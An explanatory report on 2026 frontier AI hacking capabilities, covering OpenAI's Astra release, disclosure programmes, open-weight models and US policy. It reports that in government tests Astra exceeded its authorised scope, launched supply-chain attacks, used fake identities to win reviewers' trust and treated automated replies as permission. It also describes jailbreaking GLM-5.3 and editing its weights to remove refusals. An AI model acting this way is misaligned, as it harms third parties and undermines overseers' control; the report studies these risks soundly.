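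#### The last step

Under its framework, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no number for a tolerable risk, so the only support for that assessment is OpenAI's word.

On the same evidence, OpenAI could have kept Astra with a limited set of organisations for several months, long enough to learn how often the new monitoring missed something. Instead, it planned to move from limited to broad access within days, saying it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely available. That is a reason for wanting to release Astra, but it doesn't reduce the remaining risk.

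### The British test

The best outside evidence against the fourth step comes from AISI, which tested Astra before the launch. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use, and the code reaches them when they install or update it.

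AISI put the models in an isolated environment with a simulated internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The model then proposed attacking a target outside its assigned security test. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it, and created fake identities to submit the code. To win the simulated reviewer's trust, it first sent harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from its other identities.

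Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet.

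Astra was not consistently better behaved than Sol. It stayed within its limits far more often in OpenAI's tests but broke them more than four times as often in AISI's. Both results could be accurate, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to break limits. OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to leave the test machinery alone without teaching it a general rule about other people's systems. Ability may also explain part of the difference, since Sol may have started some attacks that it could not finish.

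#### From the simulation to the product

The 29.2% comes from a situation AISI chose as likely to bring out the behaviour, so it is not an estimate of how often the released Astra attacks someone. Most customers never ask for anything similar, and the public product has the classifiers that AISI turned off, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity.

The result shows what those safeguards have to stop. If they blocked 99% of the attacks in situations like AISI's, Astra would still complete an attack in about one in 340 runs, and a company running thousands of security agents might see several. Nobody has published the actual blocking rate, so OpenAI's claim that the product is safe in such situations depends on safeguards that this test left out. This matters most for approved defenders, who use Astra for security work with fewer blocks on exploits, although the monitoring for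 unauthorised behaviour stays on.

AISI thought that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. The model might have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt, or less because it suspected a test. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

OpenAI disclosed the British work in the system card it published at launch. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement omitted it, while telling readers that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair, because anyone who read only the announcement would have missed the test that did not favour Astra.

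### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. AISI had found the same problem in the original Astra, but OpenAI had released that model.

The reports give no figures for GPT-6.1, so the decision has at least two possible explanations. The new model may have behaved worse than Astra in OpenAI's tests, or the company may have become stricter during September, when one of its models in training got onto the internet and OpenAI paused training again. The decision at least shows that improvement from one model to the next isn't guaranteed and that OpenAI's alignment tests can block a launch, which critics of the Astra release could reasonably have doubted.

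OpenAI published the system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated this model Critical for cybersecurity too and reported that its resistance to some jailbreaks had declined.

OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, and released it on November 5 to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised attack work such as penetration testing. It planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

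GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating as Astra, but OpenAI could not make it safe for the public in the same way. Most Astra customers want help with programming, research or office work, so the company can block exploit development and still have a useful product. GPT-6 Cyber is in large part meant for exploit development. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, that GPT-6 Cyber also beats Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

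OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. An attacker with a model like this could afford many such searches, which supports the decision to limit access.

The model can exceed its instructions even when the customer has been vetted. In a version of the ExploitGym test with planted targets, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Even at the better rate, 1,000 similar tasks would carry about an even chance of at least one violation. OpenAI added monitoring for unauthorised behaviour, restricted the riskiest tools to approved network addresses,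 and has the model check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk work.

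## Does a head start help defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted users more hacking ability than they give the public, partly so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare this head start to an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its spread to everyone. In 2025, they proposed giving AI tools early to small groups of organisations that much other software depends on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing a year later.

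According to the theory, a head start protects users from a given flaw only if defenders find it, confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw. Defenders can't start until somebody with access to the model examines the software.

### Who gets access

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the eleven partners it named in April 2026 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model free until their credits ran out, and would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

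OpenAI preferred to give more people access and vary what each could do. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave defenders who qualified different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work. Its later Daybreak programme separates defensive work (Daybreak Blue) from authorised attacks such as penetration testing (Daybreak Red).

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they receive | Who is left out or has to wait |
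|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Large technology and security companies, and maintainers of critical software | Mythos Preview without blocks on hacking requests, and free use at first | Most small organisations, and most that run software but don't write it |
| Trusted Access | Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks | GPT-5.4-Cyber, at several levels | Defenders in allied countries, whom OpenAI planned to add over time |
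| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Astra with fewer blocks on defensive work | Anyone who needs help with advanced attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Approved customers who carry out authorised attacks | GPT-6 Cyber | Approved customers outside the first selection |

The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of the three levels of its Cyber Verification Program, which other security professionals can apply to join. Anthropic's large business customers can also have Mythos scan their code without joining the program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026). For each flaw, they get an explanation of how an attacker could reach it and a suggested patch.

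Glasswing's choice of partners makes sense for finding flaws. A hospital rarely writes its own software, so it may gain more from a fix by its suppliers than from using Mythos. But the hospital still has to install the fix. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, water companies and ports often lack the staff to install fixes quickly, and that neither company had a concrete plan to help them. They want governments to decide which of these organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to set the tools up.

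Glasswing's confidentiality rules also limited who benefited, because partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that the partners had asked for secrecy because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Lawmakers and others objected that the rules could disadvantage smaller organisations. In May Anthropic began letting partners share findings with industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards.

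Researchers outside these programmes have only the public versions, and Astra's gives almost no help with proof-of-concept exploits. Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, criticised Anthropic in September for pausing outside safety tests just as OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Google limited its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders.

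Vetting can also fail, and people without approval reportedly gained access to Mythos. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least close an account when it discovers unauthorized access.

### From report to installed patch

Suppose Claude searches the software of the online shop in the earlier example and finds that it never checks whose invoice a customer is opening. This is only a candidate finding. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic skips this check for some findings, for instance when maintainers ask to see everything.

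Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 90 days before Anthropic makes a flaw public, for reports sent before 2027. It allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress and sets a target of seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. If maintainers do not answer within 30 days, Anthropic tries to involve an outside coordinator.

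The maintainers then write the missing check and test whether it breaks anything else. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports in 2024, one reason administrators also test patches before installing them. After the maintainers release the patch, Anthropic waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that shops have time to install it. If the maintainers release the patch on the last day of the 90-day period, Anthropic publishes the details 135 days after the report.

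But an attacker does not need those details, because a model can help build an exploit from the patch itself. A shop that has not installed the patch may therefore be in more danger the day the maintainers release it than the day before.

### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, or 6%, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The following counts from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) are for November 2. They cover open-source software and include findings by other Claude models.

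| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched 12.4% of the findings reported to them and 1.7% of everything the model had found (629 of 37,966). April's figure of under 1% was also a share of all findings, so it should be compared with the 1.7%.

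Maintainers have fixed 12.4% of the flaws reported to them, but only 1.7% of all the candidate flaws Claude found. Both figures probably understate the progress somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that do not exist. Many of the candidates may also be duplicates, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone.

#### Is it just too early?

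Anthropic said in May that the low number of patches was partly due to the 90 days not having run out. By November, this explained much less, because the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by May 22 were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, 967 of the flaws, or 61%, would still have had no patch.

That calculation may be slightly too pessimistic. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates, and the May figure probably included some of these. But maintainers would appear to have usually met the deadline only if most of the 967 were duplicates.

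Anthropic has not consistently enforced the 90-day deadline either. In November it admitted that it had kept some serious flaws private for longer, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

#### Where the work piles up

Anthropic says that human review of the candidates is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. The dashboard supports this, since outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic and its partners have also confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report.

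Hiring more reviewers would send more reports to maintainers who already can't keep up. About 13% of the candidates had reached maintainers, who had patched about 12% of those. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, so some flaws are probably waiting at Anthropic because the maintainers are busy.

Maintainers release patches much more slowly than Claude finds candidate flaws. In late August the dashboard listed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). From May to late August, maintainers released a little over three patches a day for the flaws Anthropic had reported. From then until November they released about three a day, while Claude added about 174 candidates a day. At three patches a day, the reports still open on November 2 would take about four years to clear, even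 if Anthropic sent no more.

These figures leave out an important part of Glasswing, the patching of private code, which Anthropic's dashboard does not cover. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through the programme. Some of these will be in the private code of companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which control their own updates and have paid staff to fix vulnerabilities, so patching may be much faster there than in open-source projects.

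### What the reports are like to receive

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had trouble keeping up almost from the start. Anthropic wrote in its May update that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, according to an excerpt on longform.social. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 flaws that Anthropic considered high or critical in severity.

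A report takes up the maintainer's time even when it leads to no patch. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and 202 fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger in August. He also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. The outside firms' 94% confirmation rate is consistent with this, because they count a finding as confirmed if the flaw is real, even if the maintainers already know about it or don't intend to fix it.

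Severity ratings also create work for maintainers, who use them to decide what to fix first. Among findings with both ratings, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude's ratings far more often. The contractors may have judged how bad a flaw could be in theory, whereas maintainers know how people use the software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

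Garrity also complained that the dashboard listed 421 patches when the ledger showed only 202. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in finding fault with a free source, but anyone could check these public numbers. Anthropic later corrected the data for duplicates, which suggests his suspicion was partly justified.

Anthropic tries to make the reports easier to handle by including a suggested patch where it can and by offering some open-source developers free scanning and six months of free access to Claude. Better patches from models could eventually raise the rate well above three a day, but the counts up to November show no sign of this.

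### Shorter deadlines

In November Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it discloses them. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 if they are high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The wait between a patch and the full details falls from 45 days to 30. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the company based the old limit on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw soon. It now sees this happen more often, and says that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

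Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in widely used software, is also shortening its disclosure deadline. It will cut the deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero applies the same deadline to all flaws because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find them.

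If attackers are going to find a flaw anyway, keeping it private protects nobody, and publishing it at least lets users switch off the affected feature. A deadline can also get a company to assign more staff, but a project run by a few volunteers has no extra staff to assign. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. VulnCheck had already counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

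Under the new limit, well-funded companies will therefore probably patch faster, but more flaws in other developers' software will be published without a patch. Anthropic allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The change also undermines the original case for a long head start, because if rediscovery is already common, attackers find the same flaws soon after defenders do.

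### How far behind are open-weight models?

Attackers can try to get past a closed model's safeguards, but an open-weight model is easier to abuse because anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and remove its refusals. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough limit on how long a head start can last.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated this delay by matching models with equal test results and comparing their release dates. It examined two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each also had ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network.

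On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. From these results, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

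The estimate is coarse because AISI can only compare an open model with existing closed models, which are released months apart. The simulated network gives weaker evidence than the short tasks, since AISI used few networks and could not tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or persistence. AISI also did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a mid-range Claude model seven months older, but an attempt cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A cheap model that often fails can still be useful to an attacker who can afford many attempts.

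The US government's testing center, then called CAISI, reached much the same result by another method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several public hacking tests into one scale and placed the model level with Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, with 21.4% of the possible capabilities compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2%.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused to work on an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks, so its refusals depended more on whether a request sounded criminal than on whether it asked for an exploit.

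In July, neither result settled whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open-weight models could repeat the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Judging by the next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, that might take a while. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers found Kimi K3 could not run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in an average of 20.

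### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after the earlier model. It built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on more and longer practice tasks, including security work, and the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

According to Z.ai's own figures, listed in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and it solved 105 ExploitGym tasks within the shorter time limit, up from 29. It scored slightly higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on CyberGym, but remained behind them at writing exploits.

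Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

On Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Working with researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read a visitor's files. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit chain from two publicly known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the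 model's work, and it cost $20.40.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when an open competitor looks dangerous. But Z.ai's own ExploitBench score supports the same conclusion, and in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The claim that GLM-5.3 has caught up is well supported for browser exploits but less so for other targets. Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 105, although different testers ran the two models.

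GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download on August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Glasswing's first partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start lasted between five and six months. This is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, even though the jump in April was large.

The head start was barely long enough for one cycle of coordinated disclosure. Full details of a flaw reported on April 7 could come out as late as August 20, eight days before Z.ai released the weights. But Anthropic sent most of its reports after April 7. In late August, it knew of only 421 patches for the flaws that Claude had found in open-source software.

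Vetted defenders still had an advantage because they could by then use Mythos 5, which scored 78% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's comparison. A better model lets them find harder flaws, but it doesn't protect users whose software still contains flaws that GLM-5.3 can find.

### A two-week delay

Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own products on August 14 but withheld the weights for two weeks. A report on traeai quotes the company as saying that the model's hacking ability could help attackers as well as defenders, and that selected security partners would first test the model in controlled settings. Z.ai also planned to strengthen the model's safeguards.

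During those two weeks, Z.ai could monitor how people used the model and close accounts. After August 28, it could no longer monitor or cut off anyone who had a copy. Anthropic had kept control of Fable 5, so it could withdraw the model and add a classifier after the Amazon report. Z.ai had to find any serious problem before the release, because a later correction would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

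Strengthening the refusals achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities. Even excellent refusals would not have stopped a user with the skill to do this.

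The delay could therefore protect people mainly by giving defenders time to fix flaws, but two weeks is too short for most patches. At the August 14 launch, Z.ai said its models and security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 of them were public. Few of the others can have been patched by August 28, when anyone could start using the model to search the same projects.

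Some people can't run GLM-5.3 because they lack the hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB and calls the hurdle brutal. But a criminal group or an intelligence service can rent suitable machines.

The release also helped defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI had left out. They could now run a strong security model without applying to anyone or sending private code to another company. Hugging Face had run the weaker GLM-5.2 this way in July. The release ended the head start that Glasswing's partners had over attackers and narrowed their lead over other defenders.

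### The missing comparison

Early access has helped defenders fix some important flaws. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The dashboard also lists flaws in the Linux kernel, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL. Attackers who later search the patched versions will not find those flaws.

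Nobody can yet say how many attacks this prevented. Maintainers might have found some of the flaws with the public models released in the same months, and attackers might never have found others. The number of patches therefore doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, and neither does the number of attacks, because even if attacks rose, they might have risen more without Glasswing.

Testers could get closer to an answer by having GLM-5.3 search the versions of widely used programs that were current in April and on August 28, then counting the exploitable flaws it finds in each. A large fall would mean that defenders had removed much of what a new attacker could find. Because ordinary maintenance also removes flaws, the testers would need to repeat the search on similar programs that no Glasswing member had examined. If the number of flaws fell just as fast in those programs, that would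 mean early access to Mythos had added little.

Anthropic could also compare organisations that joined Glasswing at different times. It admitted about 50 in April and about 100 more by June, so it could measure how many serious flaws remained in each group's software when the second group joined. The groups differ because the first included some of the world's largest technology companies, but matching organisations by size and type of software would remove part of that difference.

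Both comparisons would still measure the software that maintainers offer rather than the software people run, which is what attackers break into. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, but warns that users may not have installed it widely. The head start protects a hospital or a small shop only once it installs the update, and the dashboard gives no figure for installations.

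## How much warning does a developer owe before release?

A browser maker and a hospital would both like warning before a dangerous model is released, but they need different information. The browser maker can fix flaws in its own code, so it needs to know which flaws the model can find, or to have access to the model so it can look for them itself. The hospital mostly installs other companies' fixes, so it needs to know when to expect a large number of them. A government may want to know early enough to object to the release. A developer can give one of these groups months of warning and the others almost none.

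### Who learns what

OpenAI issued its first notice about Astra to the public on August 7, 2026, the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical ability. That is about as early as a company can give warning, but the notice gave no release date and named no software that Astra could break into. The owner of the online shop in the earlier example would have learned that hacking might soon get easier, but not whether the shop's code was at risk.

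When Anthropic reports a flaw, it tells one maintainer exactly what to fix and tells almost nobody else. Giving defenders the model instead lets them find flaws in their own systems, if they have the staff to run it and act on the results.

The public may also have had a warning already. Meserole, whose organisation represents the large developers, told Congress in June that the latest models' abilities followed a long trend and "should not have come as a surprise". In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading public models went on to score about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. Meserole also pointed to the zero-days that AI agents had been finding since 2024.

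His evidence concerns programming and finding flaws. It would not have prepared anyone for the jump in building exploits, where Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A trend also doesn't show when a particular model will launch, so a hospital can't use it to plan staffing.

Some recipients of a warning can object to a release, but in 2026 few could prevent one. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan in the spring to give another 70 companies access to Mythos. Anthropic had expanded its access programme anyway by June. Officials made no such objection to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to all its customers with safeguards. The government did stop the release of Fable 5 with an export-control order, but only three days after the launch.

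### The intervals compared

The table compares the time between each model's first public mention and its wider release with two other periods that matter to defenders.

| Interval | Length | What defenders could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to launch of Fable 5 | 63 days | Vetted partners could search their software with Mythos Preview |
| First Astra notice to start of the rollout | 27 days | Vetted defenders could use an older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, from August 10 |
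| Launch of GLM-5.3 to release of its weights | 14 days | Customers could use the model through Z.ai's own products |
| Longest wait under Anthropic's 2026 disclosure policy, from report to full details | 135 days | Maintainers could write a patch and users could install it |
| Delay of open-weight models behind closed ones, as AISI estimated it | 4–7 months | Those with access to a closed model could use it before attackers had an equal |

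Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class, but nobody outside the company could have known the date would be June 9, so the 63 days were not a notice period. OpenAI's 27 days had no known end either, because the company set no launch date when it announced its concerns. It confirmed the Critical rating only two days before the rollout.

All three intervals were shorter than the 90 days Anthropic gave maintainers to fix a flaw. A maintainer who received a report on April 7 still had 27 days left when Fable 5 launched. A maintainer would have had 63 days left at the rollout if the report had arrived on the day of the Astra notice, and 76 days left when the weights came out if it had arrived on the day GLM-5.3 launched. Under the shorter limits that apply from 2027, the whole process for a serious flaw should take at most 60 days, which would have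 fitted inside the first interval but not the other two.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic and OpenAI, because the public versions of Fable 5 and Astra have safeguards that block most exploit development. If those safeguards hold, defenders keep their head start after the public launch. They lose it when attackers get the same ability without restrictions, through a jailbreak, a theft or an open-weight model.

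The comparison is fair to Z.ai because it released weights that it can't recall and that anyone could use without its safeguards. Its release was the least reversible of the three and should have had the longest interval, but it had the shortest.

### Warnings to everyone

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote of the coming change in attack and defence. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented and linked it to fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would soon catch up with American models.

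The estimate was good, as Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights 67 days later. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 76 days before the statement, so the agencies were mostly confirming a warning organisations had already received. Their confirmation may still have helped, because a hospital's board can more easily dismiss a company's claims about its own product than a statement from five governments.

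The developers made their own appeal in August with OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Anthropic and more than 100 other companies joined the warning, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

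The signatories asked every organisation to work on its defences as urgently as it would respond to a live incident. They said an organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, using cheaper models for broad searches and saving the strongest models for the hardest problems. If it can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should add other protections and check that they work. The signatories also wanted governments to pay for defence for services that can't afford it and to expand trusted access faster.

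The letter's signatories asked AI developers for model access, funding, training and hands-on help, as well as "credible threat assessments" for governments, security partners and open-source maintainers. These requests partly address Ee and Kraprayoon's complaint that developers had no concrete plan for hospitals and water companies, though the letter gives no sums or dates.

The signatories did not ask developers to do anything about the timing of releases, such as announcing launch dates, waiting until defenders were ready or letting an outsider object. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI and Anthropic control when much of the new ability reaches the public. A hospital that read the letter in August would have known to hurry, but not that OpenAI would start rolling out Astra on September 3.

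Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) quoted its technology editor as calling the situation "almost reminiscent of Y2K", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Organisations preparing for 2000 knew the deadline and which mistake to look for, but the 2026 warnings gave most organisations no date and no specific flaw to fix.

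### What the law requires

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to announce a model a fixed number of days before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires them to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, so a report on launch day is enough. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, did not cover any of the releases discussed here because it takes effect in January 2027.

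Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training computation. This can give the Commission months of notice, since companies plan their computing power in advance. But the notification covers the size of the training run and not the model's hacking ability, and the developer doesn't have to send it to software makers. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market.

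#### The American plan for vetting

The US federal government came closest to creating a notice period, though only a voluntary one. In late May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an executive order on advanced AI after inviting leading AI executives to the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2.

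The May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the signed order allows up to 30. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that this period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get the model early. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could take part and give the government only a week.

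The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. Mondaq's *New AI executive order addresses frontier models and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government can therefore tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but can't use this process to stop its release.

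Developers who take part may learn little in return. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that officials have no deadline for responding and will share their assessments only "as appropriate". Developers also have few ways to contest a decision that a model falls under the framework, because the order contains no definite standard and the tests may be classified.

On August 4, officials reviewed the draft framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies invited to take part would see the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public does not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. A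 software maker outside the group can't tell whether officials considered and rejected it or never considered it.

#### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies committed to internal controls, including measures to stop models from hacking, and to an internal team that checks those controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that they promised outside audits and evaluations. None of these commitments covers how long a company waits between a warning and a release.

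The accord is voluntary too, but it could have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model caused damage, the victims might argue that its developer had skipped a check that competitors considered normal. They would have a harder time arguing that the developer gave too little notice, because the industry has no normal notice period.

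A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

### Is vulnerability disclosure a good model?

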